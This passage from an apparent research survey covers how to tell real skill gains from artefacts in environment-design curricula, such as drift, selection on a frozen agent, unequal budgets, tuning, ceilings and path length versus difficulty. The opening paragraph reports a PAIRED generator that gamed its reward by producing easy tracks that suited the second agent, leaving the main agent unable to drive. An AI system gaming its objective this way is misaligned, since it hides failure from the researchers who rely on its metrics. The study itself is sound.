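A fall in a statistic can also be informative. In a car-racing environment, PAIRED's tracks became simpler during training. Its generator was rewarded when the second agent outperformed the main one, and it had found easy tracks that happened to suit the second agent better. The main agent ended up unable to drive even ordinary tracks. A researcher who recorded only the generator's reward could have missed this.

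### Structure instead of size

Block counts, path lengths and stump heights all measure amounts. Several recent papers have recorded or used features that change what the agent has to do, such as steps it must take in a certain order.

The useful statistic for keys and doors is the share of levels that the agent cannot solve without using a key. The number of keys and doors is not enough, because the agent can ignore them in most of the random mazes of Mead and colleagues. To test a level, the researcher can run a shortest-path search that treats locked doors as walls. If the search reaches the goal, the key is optional. If it fails, but a search that keeps track of keys succeeds, the key is necessary. In a level with several doors, the researcher can count the ones that every solution has to open by making one door at a time impossible to open and checking whether the goal becomes unreachable.

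This share would show whether a curriculum contains the skill at all. Mead and colleagues found that PLR with the usual regret estimates did very badly on test mazes that all required the key. They argue that those estimates fail to identify the few levels where the key matters, and that these levels become harder to find by random sampling as the grid grows from 13 by 13 to 21 by 21.

Their own generator builds the maze while the agent explores, filling in only the cells that come into view. The number of blocks in a finished level, one of the older statistics, therefore depends on how far the agent walked. An agent that wanders will appear to have faced a more complex environment than one that goes straight to the goal.

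**Stages in a task.** Furelos-Blanco and colleagues vary the instructions as well as the level. Their method, ATLAS, represents each task as a reward machine, a diagram in which every state is a stage of the task and every arrow is an event that moves the agent to another stage. "Go to a ball, then go to a red square" has three states: nothing done, ball reached, and finished. Tasks in the main experiment have two to six states. During training, the stored problems gained rooms, objects and states, even in a version that began with one room, one object and a single step. In a further experiment, where tasks could branch, the researchers also tracked the number of routes through the diagram and their average length, and both rose.

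The number of stages can climb steeply even when the curriculum brings no measurable benefit over random sampling. When they drew tasks that mentioned only objects present in the level, 83.4% of random problems were solvable, and agents trained on random problems did as well on the test set as agents trained with a curriculum, at about 92%. The curriculum still appeared, and for PLR it was more pronounced than before. By the end of training, PLR favoured tasks with five or six states, up from three or four.

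The second result is that performance hardly changed when the researchers limited the agent's summary of the diagram, which normally covers the whole diagram, to the current stage and its immediate neighbours. They took this as a sign that the agent with the full summary had also settled on a short-sighted strategy. For such an agent, a five-step task amounts to five short tasks in a row. The number of states is then closer to a measure of task size than of sophistication, even though it is a statistic of structure.

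It also leaves out any step that the instructions do not mention, so a very short specification can still require longer planning. In one of the test problems, the agent has to carry keys to get through locked doors, but the task mentions only the places it must visit. In another, the agent must face a square, and unlocking the wrong door makes the problem impossible.

**Novelty.** POET measures how new a level is by the distance between its settings and those of other levels, so a taller stump counts as new even if every agent deals with it in the same way. *Enhanced POET* replaced this measure with one based on how agents rank on each level. The algorithm runs all current and archived agents on a level, limits very low and very high scores to fixed bounds, and converts the scores to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two levels is the distance between their lists of ranks.

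With three agents, for example, flat ground might give the ranks (−0.5, 0, 0.5). Any longer flat course that leaves the order unchanged has a distance of zero from the first. A course with stumps might reverse the order, because a gait with one leg raised wastes energy on the flat but clears obstacles, and the distance would then be √2, or about 1.41. Because the measure ignores changes that don't reorder the agents, it is a useful check on curves of environment size, but it needs a varied population of agents, and most later methods train only one.

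Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, offer an alternative for a single agent. They collect the pairs of state and action that the agent went through on recent levels and fit a probability distribution to them, made up of several overlapping bell curves. They then run the agent on a new level and calculate how improbable its experience there is:

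$$\text{novelty} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i)$$

Here x₁ to x_n are the pairs from the new level and p is the fitted distribution. If the pairs on one level are each a tenth as probable as those on another, its novelty is 2.3 higher. This measure improves on POET's because it can give different scores to two courses with identical settings, which can have quite different obstacles.

This score depends on the agent's behaviour as well as the level. It also depends on a moving window of recent experience, so an old kind of level can become novel again after a long absence, and an empty room may score highly after a thousand intricate mazes. A high score shows that the generator is still varying the agent's experience, but a researcher would need other statistics to know whether that experience is becoming more complex.

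**Tools and dependencies.** Tasks for language-model agents have no floor plan, but many involve calling tools, such as a search engine or a database. The number of calls or of different tools corresponds to block count, and the longest sequence of calls in which each needs the result of the one before corresponds to a chain of locked doors. Looking up the weather in ten cities takes ten calls, but none depends on another. Finding a customer's last order, then the company that shipped it, then the parcel's location takes only three calls, but the second and third each need the previous result. Adding forty more cities to the first task makes it five times as long without adding any dependencies. When a language model writes the tasks itself, it is worth checking whether they are only getting longer in this way.

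A dependency graph usually describes the solution the task's designer had in mind. If the agent finds a tool that returns the parcel's location from the customer's name, it can replace a chain of three calls with one. Researchers should therefore compare the graph with the calls that successful agents made.

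## Ruling out growth that involves no learning

Block counts and path lengths can rise even when the agent learns nothing. Random changes to an empty room add walls on average, and one method may be allowed to place more walls than another. Researchers may also have picked the settings that gave the highest curve. Conversely, a curve can go flat when the room is full even though the agent is still improving.

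### Drift from a simple start

Suppose a program picks one of the 169 cells of an empty maze at random and flips it, so that an open cell becomes a wall or a wall becomes an open cell. It repeats this t times, and no agent ever enters the maze. When the maze has B walls, the next flip removes one with probability B/169 and otherwise adds one, so the expected change is 1 − 2B/169. Starting from zero, the expected number of walls after t flips is

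$$E[B_t] = \frac{169}{2}\left(1-\left(1-\frac{2}{169}\right)^t\right)$$

This comes to 32 walls after 40 flips and 59 after 100, and it levels off at 84.5, which is half the cells. On a plot it would look much like a learning curve. This kind of calculation is a null model, a version of the process without learning or selection that shows how much a measure would grow anyway.

ACCEL starts from empty rooms, so it is the obvious method to compare with this model. According to the appendix of *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, it makes five random edits to produce each new maze. A block that lands on the goal or the agent replaces it, and the program then moves the displaced object to a random cell. The null model has no goal to move, and it leaves out ACCEL's selection for high regret on purpose. But the description of the edits also leaves open how often they add a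 wall and how often they remove one, and this makes a large difference:

| What one edit does | Expected walls after 40 edits | After 200 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a random cell | 32 | 77 |
| Picks a random cell and makes it wall or open with equal chance | 18 | 59 |
| Adds or removes a wall with equal chance (no effect if there is none to remove) | 5 | 11 |

All three rules add and remove blocks at random. A formula for a slightly different rule can be wrong by a factor of six, so a researcher should simulate drift with the method's own editing code.

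Starting from fuller mazes does not necessarily remove the drift. The same paper includes a version of ACCEL that starts from random mazes with 0 to 60 blocks, and its agents did about as well on unseen mazes as the standard version's. Under the flipping rule, a maze that starts with 30 walls would still grow to about 51 after 40 flips.

Unlike block count, the average shortest path would rise at first under flipping and then collapse. Random walls usually cut a large grid into separate pieces once they cover more than about 41% of it, which is about 69 walls in this room. Flipping would therefore end in mazes that mostly have no route to the goal, and the average counts those as zero. If a method's block count climbs past 69 while nearly all its mazes stay solvable, something is selecting among the mazes. The selection need not be based on regret, because a program that only checked for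 a route would have the same effect.

For walking terrain, drift is a weaker explanation. ACCEL's courses start with stumps up to 0.4 high, gaps up to 0.8 wide and a roughness below 0.6. One edit moves a stump limit by 0.2, a gap limit by 0.4 or the roughness by up to 0.6. Suppose each of the three settings behind POET's difficulty labels receives 100 edits, which are equally likely to raise or lower it but never take it below zero. The chance of reaching the threshold is then 25% for stumps, 14% for gaps and 20% for roughness. If the settings drift independently, about 0.7% of courses reach all three thresholds and count as "extremely challenging". Drift could therefore explain a large share of such courses in ACCEL's store only if they had gone through far more edits than this.

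Random sampling produces extremely challenging courses much more easily. ACCEL's design space allows stumps up to 5, gaps up to 10 and roughness up to 10. A generator that drew each of these three settings uniformly from its range would meet all the thresholds 11% of the time. Creating an extremely challenging course therefore requires no learning, and the difficult part is creating one that the agent can learn to cross.

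### Passive and driven trends

Biologists have faced this problem with the history of life. The largest and most complex organisms today are far larger and more complex than the first ones, but the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that this does not show that evolution favours complexity. Life began close to the lowest complexity an organism can have, so when lineages began to vary, the range could only expand upwards.

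In 1994 the biologist Daniel McShea named the two possibilities. In a passive trend, lineages become simpler about as often as they become more complex, except near the lower limit, and the average rises because the range spreads away from that limit. In a driven trend, most lineages move in the same direction. The two are easy to confuse. For example, the average horse has become larger over the past 20 million years, but only some lineages grew; others stayed the same size or shrank.

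Two of the biologists' tests also work for generated levels. The simpler one is to check whether the simplest levels in the store stay equally simple while average complexity rises. If they do, the trend is probably passive. A researcher can check this by plotting a low percentile of the block count, such as the fifth, alongside the mean.

The other test compares ancestors well above the lower limit with their descendants. In a passive trend, about half of these descendants should be simpler than their ancestors. Palaeontologists can rarely identify the actual ancestor of a fossil, but an editing algorithm can record the parent of every level.

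However, a driven trend can occur without selection. The flipping model has no selection, yet nearly every lineage in it gains walls because the editing rule favours adding them (at 30 walls, 82% of flips add another). A better test compares the offspring that the algorithm keeps with all the offspring it proposes. If each offspring is made with five flips, parents with 30 walls produce offspring with 33.1 walls on average. If the kept offspring also average 33.1, selection contributes nothing to the growth in wall count. If they average 34.5, selection adds 1.4 walls per generation and the editing rule adds the other 3.1.

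### A neutral shadow

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, built a control that removes selection and keeps nearly everything else. They studied Echo, John Holland's simulation in which simple creatures fight, trade and mate while competing for resources. They paired each run with a "neutral shadow", a second population in which a randomly chosen creature reproduced whenever one was born in Echo, with the same mutation rate, and a randomly chosen creature died whenever one died in Echo. The shadow creatures did nothing else, so no genotype could survive longer by being better adapted.

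Bedau and colleagues measured how long genotypes persisted and subtracted the shadow's figure from Echo's. With almost no mutation, a single genotype occupied the whole population and aged by one unit per time step. The raw measure therefore rose linearly throughout the simulation, but it rose equally in the shadow, so the difference was zero. At moderate mutation rates, when agents interacted often and needed many resources to survive, genotypes persisted much longer in Echo than in the shadow, which is good evidence of adaptation.

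Diversity, measured as the number of genotypes present, was higher in the shadow than in Echo in that same region, because natural selection removes poorly adapted genotypes in Echo. Using diversity as a measure of adaptation would therefore have wrongly ranked the shadow above Echo.

A shadow of ACCEL would take little compute, because no agent has to play its levels. Each time ACCEL stored an edited level, the shadow would make the same number of edits to a randomly chosen level of its own and store the result. Each time ACCEL discarded a level, the shadow would discard one at random. A researcher could run a hundred shadows and plot their range behind the real curve. A second set that rejects unsolvable mazes would also be worth running, because avoiding impossible levels is a much smaller achievement than finding levels suited to the agent.

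One ablation in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* replaced the edited levels with an equal number of extra random ones, and average success on unseen mazes fell from 0.79 to 0.58. This shows that editing helped the agent, but none of the paper's ablations measured drift. To measure it, the researchers would have had to keep the editing and remove the selection.

### Selection without learning

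A curve that rises well above the shadow's is evidence of selection, but selection can raise a curve even when the agent never changes. Suppose an agent can cross a nearly empty room and its network is frozen. An algorithm that selects for high regret will discard the nearly empty rooms, store mazes with more walls, and settle on the mazes where this agent's regret is highest. The block count will rise and then level off, although the agent has learned nothing.

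PLR is open to the same objection, even though drawing every new level from a fixed distribution makes it immune to drift. In the maze experiments of Jiang and colleagues, it stored 4,000 levels and drew a new one in about half its episodes. After 10,000 draws, the store could hold the top 40% by score. A run of 250 million steps has at least a million episodes, and so about half a million draws, after which the store could hold the top 0.8%. If a frozen agent's scores simply rose with path length, and path lengths followed a bell curve, the average path length in the store would rise from about 1 standard deviation above the mean to about 2.7 without any learning. Real scores are noisier and PLR also takes the age of a score into account, so the effect would be smaller, but in the same direction.

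The check is to run the whole algorithm with the agent frozen. This takes less compute than a normal run because the network isn't updated. Any growth in a normal run beyond the frozen run's curve depends on the agent having changed. It is best to freeze both an early checkpoint and a late one. If the late agent's levels settle at a higher complexity than the early agent's, what the agent learned in between has affected which levels the algorithm selects.

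### Unequal budgets

In the first PAIRED experiments, PAIRED had a budget of 50 walls and the random baseline had 25. Because some random placements land on existing walls, 50 placements produce about 43 separate walls and 25 produce about 23. An untrained program placing walls at random with PAIRED's budget could therefore have produced almost twice as many walls as the baseline.

When each method used 50 walls, random generation performed better. Jiang and colleagues explain that random mazes with so many walls contain enough structure to teach an agent to navigate well. After about 500 million steps, random generation and all the replay methods solved nearly every test maze, so their scores were too close to compare usefully. They therefore used 25 walls for every method in their main experiments, and random generation again had the better average.

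Their experiments differed from the 2020 ones in that the agents saw a 7-by-7 patch of cells instead of 5 by 5, the generator placed the start and goal after the walls, and some training settings were different. The difference in budgets therefore may not explain all of the original result. But PAIRED's advantage on unseen mazes disappeared when the budgets were equal, which is a serious problem for the claim that its generator trains better agents.

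The claim that the generator's levels grew more complex is better supported, because PAIRED's levels still became slowly more complex when every method had 25 walls. But random generation produced better agents, so even a real rise in environment complexity is weak evidence of skill.

Training budgets can also be unequal. ACCEL used 369 million steps in the maze and PLR used 327 million for the same number of agent updates. ACCEL needed 13% more because it also has to test its edited levels. The gap in computing time is larger. Jiang and colleagues needed about 40 hours to train for 250 million steps with random levels and about 160 hours with PAIRED, which also trains a second agent and a generator. Training with random levels for 160 hours would have allowed about four times as many steps. None of these measures is the only correct basis for comparison, so a paper should report steps, updates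 and hours.

A stricter control copies only the generator's wall count. For each maze the learned generator produces, a program places the same number of walls at random, and a second agent trains on these random mazes in the same order. If the second agent becomes as capable as the first, the first agent benefited from the number of walls and not from how the generator arranged them.

### Choosing settings by the measure itself

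Dennis and colleagues tried many settings for their generators, including the size of the network, how much randomness to encourage in its choices, and which of two methods to use for building a maze. For the complexity plots, they chose the settings with the highest solved path length in the last 20% of training. They therefore reported the same measure they had optimised.

The best of many noisy results tends to look better than it really is. Suppose 40 settings are equally good, but chance shifts the average path length of each by about one move. The best of the 40 will look about 2.2 moves better than it is, and the best of 10 about 1.5. PAIRED and the minimax baselines had the same search over the shared settings, but PAIRED could also try training both agents on regret instead of the ordinary reward, and counting negative regret as zero. These two yes-or-no options can turn 10 combinations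 into 40, which in this example would give PAIRED an unearned advantage of about 0.6 moves.

That is small compared with PAIRED's average of about 15 moves. Selection of this sort is also unlikely to produce a steady rise in all five seeds if there was none. The comparison with minimax is reasonably fair, because the researchers chose the minimax settings by the same measure. Equal tuning did much less for random generation, because the agent's settings cannot lengthen the paths in levels drawn from a fixed distribution. The figure of 15 is best read as PAIRED's result with a favourable design, since the search also covered the sweeping design that scored about 2.

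The tuning is a bigger problem for the link between complexity and performance on unseen mazes, because Dennis and colleagues tuned the agents in those tests differently from the ones in the complexity plots. The generator behind the plots had 128 filters and no bonus for randomness, and its agents trained on the ordinary reward. The generator behind the tests had 64 filters and a bonus for randomness, and its agents trained on regret. Dennis and colleagues argue that PAIRED's test results "can be explained by the complexity of the generated environments", but they measured the plotted complexity in different training runs.

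The paper suggests that complexity and performance on unseen mazes may not always rise together. In a direct comparison, agents trained on the ordinary reward reached higher complexity than agents trained on regret, but the results on unseen mazes came from the agents trained on regret. Plotting both measures for both sets of agents would have shown how closely the measures were related.

Later papers avoided this problem. Jiang and colleagues, and then the ACCEL paper, chose their maze settings by performance on three validation mazes, so they did not select for high complexity curves. But those three mazes were also among the test mazes, so the test scores have a milder version of the problem. Without them, the average return in Jiang and colleagues' 25-wall results is 0.38 for random generation and 0.12 for PAIRED, so the ranking does not depend on those mazes.

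### Ceilings in the design space

Growth can stop for reasons unrelated to the agent. PAIRED's generator can place at most 50 walls, which is enough for a route of 72 moves. Without that limit, six barriers of twelve walls each would turn the room into a single corridor 96 moves long, and routes can't get much longer than that. A plateau near either length means that the generator has reached its limit, whether or not the agent is still learning.

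The reward can create a softer limit, because unsolved long mazes have less regret than unsolved short ones. An optimal agent needs 108 actions, including turns, for the 96-move corridor and earns 0.61, against 0.93 for a 20-step maze. Longer routes therefore benefit a generator less and less, well before the room is full. The editing rule can also impose a limit. Under random flipping, the block count settles at 84.5, so a plateau near that number would suggest drift.

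The racing experiments of Jiang and colleagues show that a limit on the complexity of training levels need not limit agents' skill. Their generators define each track by at most 12 control points, so the generated tracks could never become as intricate as the test tracks, which copy real Formula One circuits. On those circuits, agents trained only on replayed high-regret tracks still had an average return of 534, compared with 341 for agents trained on random tracks. A statistic of the training tracks that has a hard upper limit could miss much of that difference.

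To test whether a limit on the design space is causing a plateau, a researcher can raise the limit and continue training from a late checkpoint. If the curve starts to climb again, the limit was the cause. If it stays flat, either the agent has stopped improving or the generator can no longer find suitable levels, and success rates on a fixed set of levels help to distinguish the two. Enhanced POET goes further and replaces the original POET's fixed list of obstacle settings with a richer way of drawing terrain.

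### Controls to run and report

- **Drift.** Run the method's own editing code with random selection at least 100 times, with and without a check for solvability, and plot the range behind the real curve.
- **Frozen agent.** Run the full algorithm with an early and a late checkpoint that no longer learn.
- **Budgets.** Give every method the same limits on what it can build. Report the number of walls actually placed, the training steps, the updates and the computing time.
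- **Tuning.** Choose settings by a measure other than the one in the plot, then retrain with new seeds. State how many settings each method had, and report complexity and test results for the same agents.
- **Ceilings.** Mark the highest possible value on every plot, give the share of levels close to it, and repeat at least one run with a higher limit.

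## Telling longer tasks from harder ones

A training run can pass all of those controls without showing what the agent learned. Solved path length rises whether the agent has found new ways to solve mazes, is using an old way for longer, or is using it with fewer mistakes.

### One rule for mazes of any size

The agents behind some of the best-known curves relied heavily on a single rule. Jiang and colleagues observed that the agent trained with their improved version of PLR solved mazes by approximately following a right-hand rule, keeping the wall on its right. The successful ACCEL agents in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* roughly followed a left-hand rule.

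The ACCEL observation comes from a test on mazes far larger than any in training. The mazes measured 51 by 51 tiles and had no loops, and agents could take more than 5,000 steps per attempt. Each method trained five agents, and each agent made 100 attempts. ACCEL's agents succeeded in 53% of attempts and PLR's in 25%, while the other methods failed.

In a maze without loops, every wall connects to the outer wall. An agent that keeps following the wall therefore walks down every corridor once in each direction and must pass the goal. It needs no map and can use the same rule in a maze of any size. If the large mazes have the usual layout, with 25 by 25 rooms joined by single openings, a complete tour takes 2,496 moves and at most about 1,700 turns. That is within the time limit, so an agent that followed the wall without error would have solved every maze.

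The agents' failures must therefore have another cause. The agents may have made occasional mistakes, or in some of the five training runs they may never have learned the rule. An average over the five runs cannot distinguish these explanations.

The wall-following rule can fail in mazes with loops. An agent following the sides of a single free-standing block circles through the same eight cells until time runs out. If it starts at the outer wall and the goal is beside a free-standing wall in the middle, it can keep going round the outside without reaching the goal, unless it happens to see it. To get out of such a circle, the agent has to remember where it has been. A small maze with one detached wall can therefore test this kind of memory, which a 51 by 51 maze without loops does not test.

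The large-maze result is still good evidence that ACCEL's agents had learned a general rule instead of memorising layouts. But success on a longer maze of this type does not require a better rule, as a small room shows:

```
S............
.............
############.
.............
.............
.############
.............
.............
############.
.............
.............
.############
............G
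```

The four walls triple the shortest path from S to G, from 24 moves to 72. But they add no dead ends, and an agent that simply follows the left or right wall takes a shortest route. If a generator kept adding such walls in pairs, block count and solved path length would rise even if the agent's strategy never changed.

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon described an ant crossing a beach. Its path is winding and hard to describe, but the ant may only be heading home and going around obstacles. Most of the path's complexity comes from the beach.

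Simon's argument allows that some long paths require more than a simple rule. An ant that only headed for home could get stuck in a U-shaped trench, and would need some further ability to get out. Researchers can look for similar traps in their own levels by programming a simple rule and seeing where it fails. If a wall-follower, which takes a few lines of code, solves 90% of the late levels, their length is weak evidence that the trained agent can do more than follow walls.

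### Longer solutions from fewer mistakes

An agent can also solve longer levels because it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, mistakes are independent, and any mistake is fatal. The chance of completing t steps is then p^t, and the length at which the agent succeeds with probability s is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to explain how language models came to complete much longer tasks. The table applies it to the room above. The route takes 25 actions without walls and 80 with them, counting turns as actions.

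| Success per step | Length solved half the time | Success without walls | Success with four walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 7% | 0.02% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 78% | 45% |
| 0.995 | 138 | 88% | 67% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 98% | 92% |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the length of the tasks it completes half the time. A researcher testing single steps could easily miss this improvement of half a percentage point.

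Long tests magnify small differences in reliability, so ACCEL's large advantage could come from one. If the 51 by 51 mazes took 1,000 steps each and every mistake were fatal, success rates of 25% and 53% would mean that the agents avoided mistakes on 99.86% and 99.94% of steps. On a 100-step maze, the same two agents would succeed 87% and 94% of the time.

Assuming that every mistake is fatal is too harsh for mazes, because an agent can usually back out of a wrong corridor. The assumption is more realistic for POET's walking courses, where a fall ends the attempt.

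There is a good case that greater reliability is not a form of sophistication. The agent uses the same strategy as before and has not learned to solve a new kind of problem. Anyone who knew its error rate could have predicted the longer solutions.

The case on the other side is partly practical. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a one in two million chance of completing 138 steps, so the task is effectively impossible for it. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds about half the time. Reliability can also come from a new ability, such as noticing and correcting mistakes, which may be useful in other kinds of tasks.

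Researchers can distinguish an agent that makes fewer mistakes from one that has learned to recover from them by forcing a wrong action halfway through a level and checking whether the agent still reaches the goal. An agent that has only become less prone to mistakes should cope with the forced one no better than its earlier checkpoints did. If the later agent copes much better, it has learned to recover, and it seems right to count that as sophistication. If it only makes fewer mistakes, the improvement is better described as an ability to manage longer tasks.

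### Measuring difficulty without counting steps

A simple alternative to path length is to count the places where the agent can go wrong. These are decision points, where the route has more than one way forward, and dead ends, which are branches that lead nowhere. The room with four walls has neither, if we treat its two-cell-wide corridors as single paths. On a route with five two-way junctions, an agent choosing at random would get them all right only one time in 32.

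The depth of the dead ends matters too. A wrong turn into a three-cell dead end adds six moves, while one into a thirty-cell dead end adds sixty. The delay also depends on the agent. For example, the two dead ends in the opening maze delayed only the left-hand wall-follower.

*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for puzzles. It argues that three properties limit what a sequence model can learn. The first is how fast solutions lengthen as the puzzle grows. The other two, which don't concern length, are how many actions are available and how local the effect of each move is.

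Two junctions can look the same on a map even though one requires much more planning. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) measures this by how far ahead a very simple learner must search. The learner tries every sequence of k actions from its current state. From the end of each sequence, it continues with random actions m times and averages the returns. It then commits to the first action of the sequence with the highest average and repeats the process from the next state.

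With A actions available, each decision costs A^k × m attempts. The effective horizon combines the two numbers:

$$H = k + \log_A m$$

so that the cost of a decision is A^H. It uses the values of k and m that let the learner find the best policy most cheaply. With three actions, looking one step ahead with 27 random continuations gives a horizon of 4, or 81 attempts per decision.

Laidlaw and colleagues collected 155 deterministic environments, including Atari games and small grid worlds, and computed every state in each. In 104 of them, the action with the best average result under random play was also the best action overall, so one step of lookahead was enough in principle. PPO, the learning algorithm that trained ACCEL's agents, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that bounds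 based on the effective horizon predicted the performance of PPO and another common algorithm better than earlier theoretical bounds did.

A short task can require more lookahead than a long one. Suppose an agent can take a small reward nearby or cross a five-cell bridge over lava to reach a large one. Random play nearly always ends in the lava, so the learner has to look ahead about as far as the end of the bridge to discover that crossing is better. In a long corridor with a small reward for each new cell, looking one step ahead is enough.

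But the effective horizon still depends on length. If the only reward is at the end of a one-cell-wide corridor 72 moves long, a random walker needs 72², or 5,184, moves on average to reach it. With the usual limit of 250 steps, the walker will almost never get there, so the learner needs a huge number of random continuations. The measure correctly predicts that the corridor is hard to learn from scratch, but an agent that already follows walls would find it easy.

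Replacing the random continuations with those of an early checkpoint would make the measure more useful for claims about emergent complexity. It would then show how much lookahead the early agent would have needed on the late levels. Laidlaw and colleagues made a similar change when they used the effective horizon to predict the benefit of starting from a pre-trained policy. But the calculation requires a table of every state, which limits it to fairly small, deterministic environments.

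**Human solving times.** The time people take to solve a task can measure its difficulty independently of any learning algorithm. Jarušek and Pelánek (2010), in *Human Problem Solving*, recorded 785 hours of people playing Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. The 35 levels all had four boxes and mazes of similar size and layout, yet the median solving time ranged from about a minute to almost an hour. In difficult levels, players often spent most of their time before a bottleneck, a narrow part of the space of possible positions, and finished quickly once they had passed it.

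In *What Determines Difficulty of Transport Puzzles?*, Jarušek and Pelánek (2011) then compared solving times with the length of the shortest solution. They added Rush Hour, where the player slides cars out of the way to free a red one, and a puzzle where the player rewrites a string of symbols by fixed rules. They also built a simulated solver that moves partly at random and partly towards the goal, and used its average number of steps as a second predictor.

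| Puzzle | Rank correlation of human time with shortest solution | Rank correlation with simulated solver's steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rush Hour | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sokoban | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Symbol rewriting | 0.21 | 0.49 |

The simulated solver is more likely to choose a good move as it gets closer to the goal. Each option gets a score equal to the current distance from the goal, plus a bonus of 25 if it leads closer. When one of four options leads closer, the solver picks it 54% of the time from ten moves away and 90% of the time from one move away. A level with many wrong turns far from the goal is therefore harder for the solver than a level of the same length with few.

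Jarušek and Pelánek suggest that the length of the shortest solution predicts difficulty so well in Rush Hour partly because every move can be undone. In the other two puzzles, a player can reach a position that has no solution. Three puzzles are too few to confirm this explanation, and the Rush Hour levels also varied more in difficulty, which makes a high correlation more likely. If they are right, path length should predict difficulty better in plain mazes than in mazes with one-way doors or keys that work only once.

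Solving a maze when you can see all of it is a different task from solving it when you can see only a small patch, so a fair comparison would give people and the agent the same view. Different puzzles may also need different measures. *Human Problem Solving* (Pelánek, 2011) traced the difficulty of Sudoku to the complexity of individual steps and how the steps depend on one another. Its best measure correlated at 0.95 with human performance.

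Some researchers estimate a task's difficulty by running thousands of neural networks with random weights on it and studying the returns. This takes little compute and does not require a table of states. Policy information capacity (PIC) is the mutual information between a network's weights and its return. A task counts as easy if the weights strongly determine the return. A related measure, POIC, replaces the return with whether the agent behaved optimally.

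In *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026) tested both measures on simple robot arms that had to reach a target. They compared one-link and two-link arms because the second joint makes an arm harder to control. Training agents confirmed that the two-link arm took longer to learn and that a reward given only at the target made learning harder than a reward for getting closer.

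With rewards for getting closer, PIC was 4.20 for the two-link arm and 4.15 for a one-link arm of equal total length, so it rated the harder arm as slightly easier. POIC rated the two-link arm as easier when the only reward was at the target, a setting in which the standard learning algorithm needed an added technique to solve the task. The measures have some use, since they put the three arms in the right order when the reward came only at the target, but they would be a poor basis for deciding whether a generator's levels had become harder.

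Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that random weights rarely produce a good policy, and point out that the method includes no training or exploration. The effective horizon also uses random behaviour, but it is closer to what a learner has to do because it searches over actions and compares the results of different choices at the same state.

For language-model agents, another option is to label the sources of difficulty in each task by hand. *LiveClawBench* (Long, Du and colleagues, 2026) labels 134 office and personal-assistant tasks with factors such as dependence on several services, unstated goals and changes during the task. Among stronger models, these labels accounted for 18.6% of the variation in scores between tasks, compared with 9.6% for the subject area. The labels are useful for diagnosis, but they leave most of the variation unexplained, and these figures don't compare them with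 task length.

### Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing

The difference between length and difficulty was central to a 2025 dispute over language models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each model attempted every puzzle size 25 times, and a simulator checked every move.

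In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. But choosing the next move is easy for anyone who knows the method. Every other move shifts the smallest disk in a fixed direction, and the move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk in place.

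In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. Three pairs with a two-person boat need only 11 crossings. Just nine of the 21 possible groups for the first crossing are legal, and the solver sometimes has to bring back people who have already crossed.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed on River Crossing with three pairs. Accuracy fell as solutions became longer within each puzzle, but this pattern did not hold across puzzles. Models solved Hanoi problems of around 100 moves more than half the time and failed at much shorter problems of other kinds. Shojaee and colleagues therefore advise against using the number of moves to compare different puzzles. They suggest that River Crossing examples may have been rarer in the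 training data.

Their broader conclusion was that the models lacked general problem-solving ability, since accuracy eventually fell to zero in every puzzle. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised three main objections:

- A full list of Hanoi moves can exceed the model's output limit, and models sometimes stop early to avoid a very long answer.
- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, but the original experiment counted failures on such problems against the models.
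- The number of moves confuses mechanical execution with difficulty. Several models could write a short program for 15 disks, although they could not list the moves for far fewer.

The second objection was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues limited their revised analysis to fewer than six pairs. The first objection explains less than it seems to. Lawsen estimated that each move takes ten tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a full 12-disk solution, but most models failed before nine disks. Shojaee and colleagues added that the first mistake on eight disks typically came around move 40, long before the answer reached any limit.

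The programming test shows that the models could write a program for the method, but not that they could carry out the steps themselves. Programs for Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks, so a model can reproduce one from its training data. Lawsen also acknowledged running too few trials to draw strong statistical conclusions.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the first two objections with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so output length was no longer a problem, but the model still struggled at around eight disks. This is good evidence that output limits are not the whole explanation, but it does not rule out accumulating mistakes, because the model still had to get every move right across all the stages.

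The River Crossing results separate length from difficulty most clearly. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a problem with 100 pairs when the boat held four people, but had much more trouble with four or five pairs when the boat held three.

| River Crossing problem | Crossings needed | Result for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs, four-person boat | up to about 200 | Solved reliably |
| 5 pairs, three-person boat | 11 | Lowest success rate |

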